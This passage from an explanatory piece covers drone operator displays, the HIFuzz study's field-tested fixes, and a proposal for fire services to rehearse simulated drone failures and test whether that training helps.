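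Ideally, the switch would work at any time. Until it does, the display should show when it won't work. The display should also alert the operator to any mode change the drone makes by itself. In a 2020 accident that the same paper cites, unreliable GPS and compass signals made a drone stop holding its position automatically. The operator didn't realise this at first, and the drone crashed.

HIFuzz confirmed the throttle fix in the field, and the 2026 study checked its simulated results by flying physical drones. Nelson et al. and Pandey et al. flew only simulated drones, and the transparency review covers controlled experiments.

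Real flights matter because simulation can miss even common faults. The HIFuzz team encountered a take-off fault that occurred in about one in seven real take-offs but never in the simulator. One successful flight is weak evidence that such a fault is gone, because it would take about 20 take-offs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Rehearsing failures

Better software can remove some tasks that people often get wrong, but operators still need practice at problems that require judgement. Andersson and Othman gave their participants two practice requests to take over, because earlier research on automated driving had found that people respond much faster after the first one or two requests. An operator who has never rehearsed a failure may therefore be slowest when a real one happens. This evidence for rehearsal is only indirect, because responding faster within a session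 doesn't prove that people will make better decisions months later.

The problems that HIFuzz identified would make good exercises. An instructor could have a simulated drone change mode without warning, fail to respond to a command or reach a geofence with no action set. The timing should vary, and some sessions should contain no failure, so that operators don't learn to expect one. Some exercises should also include an odd but harmless movement that needs no intervention, because training may otherwise teach operators to take over too often.

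A fire service could test whether rehearsing failures helps by randomly assigning half of its operators to rehearse a set of them. A few months later, all the operators would face some of those failures and some new ones in a simulator. The service would count how many accidents each group prevented and how often it took over unnecessarily. The new failures are the more important test, because a real search is unlikely to go wrong in exactly the way the instructor planned.
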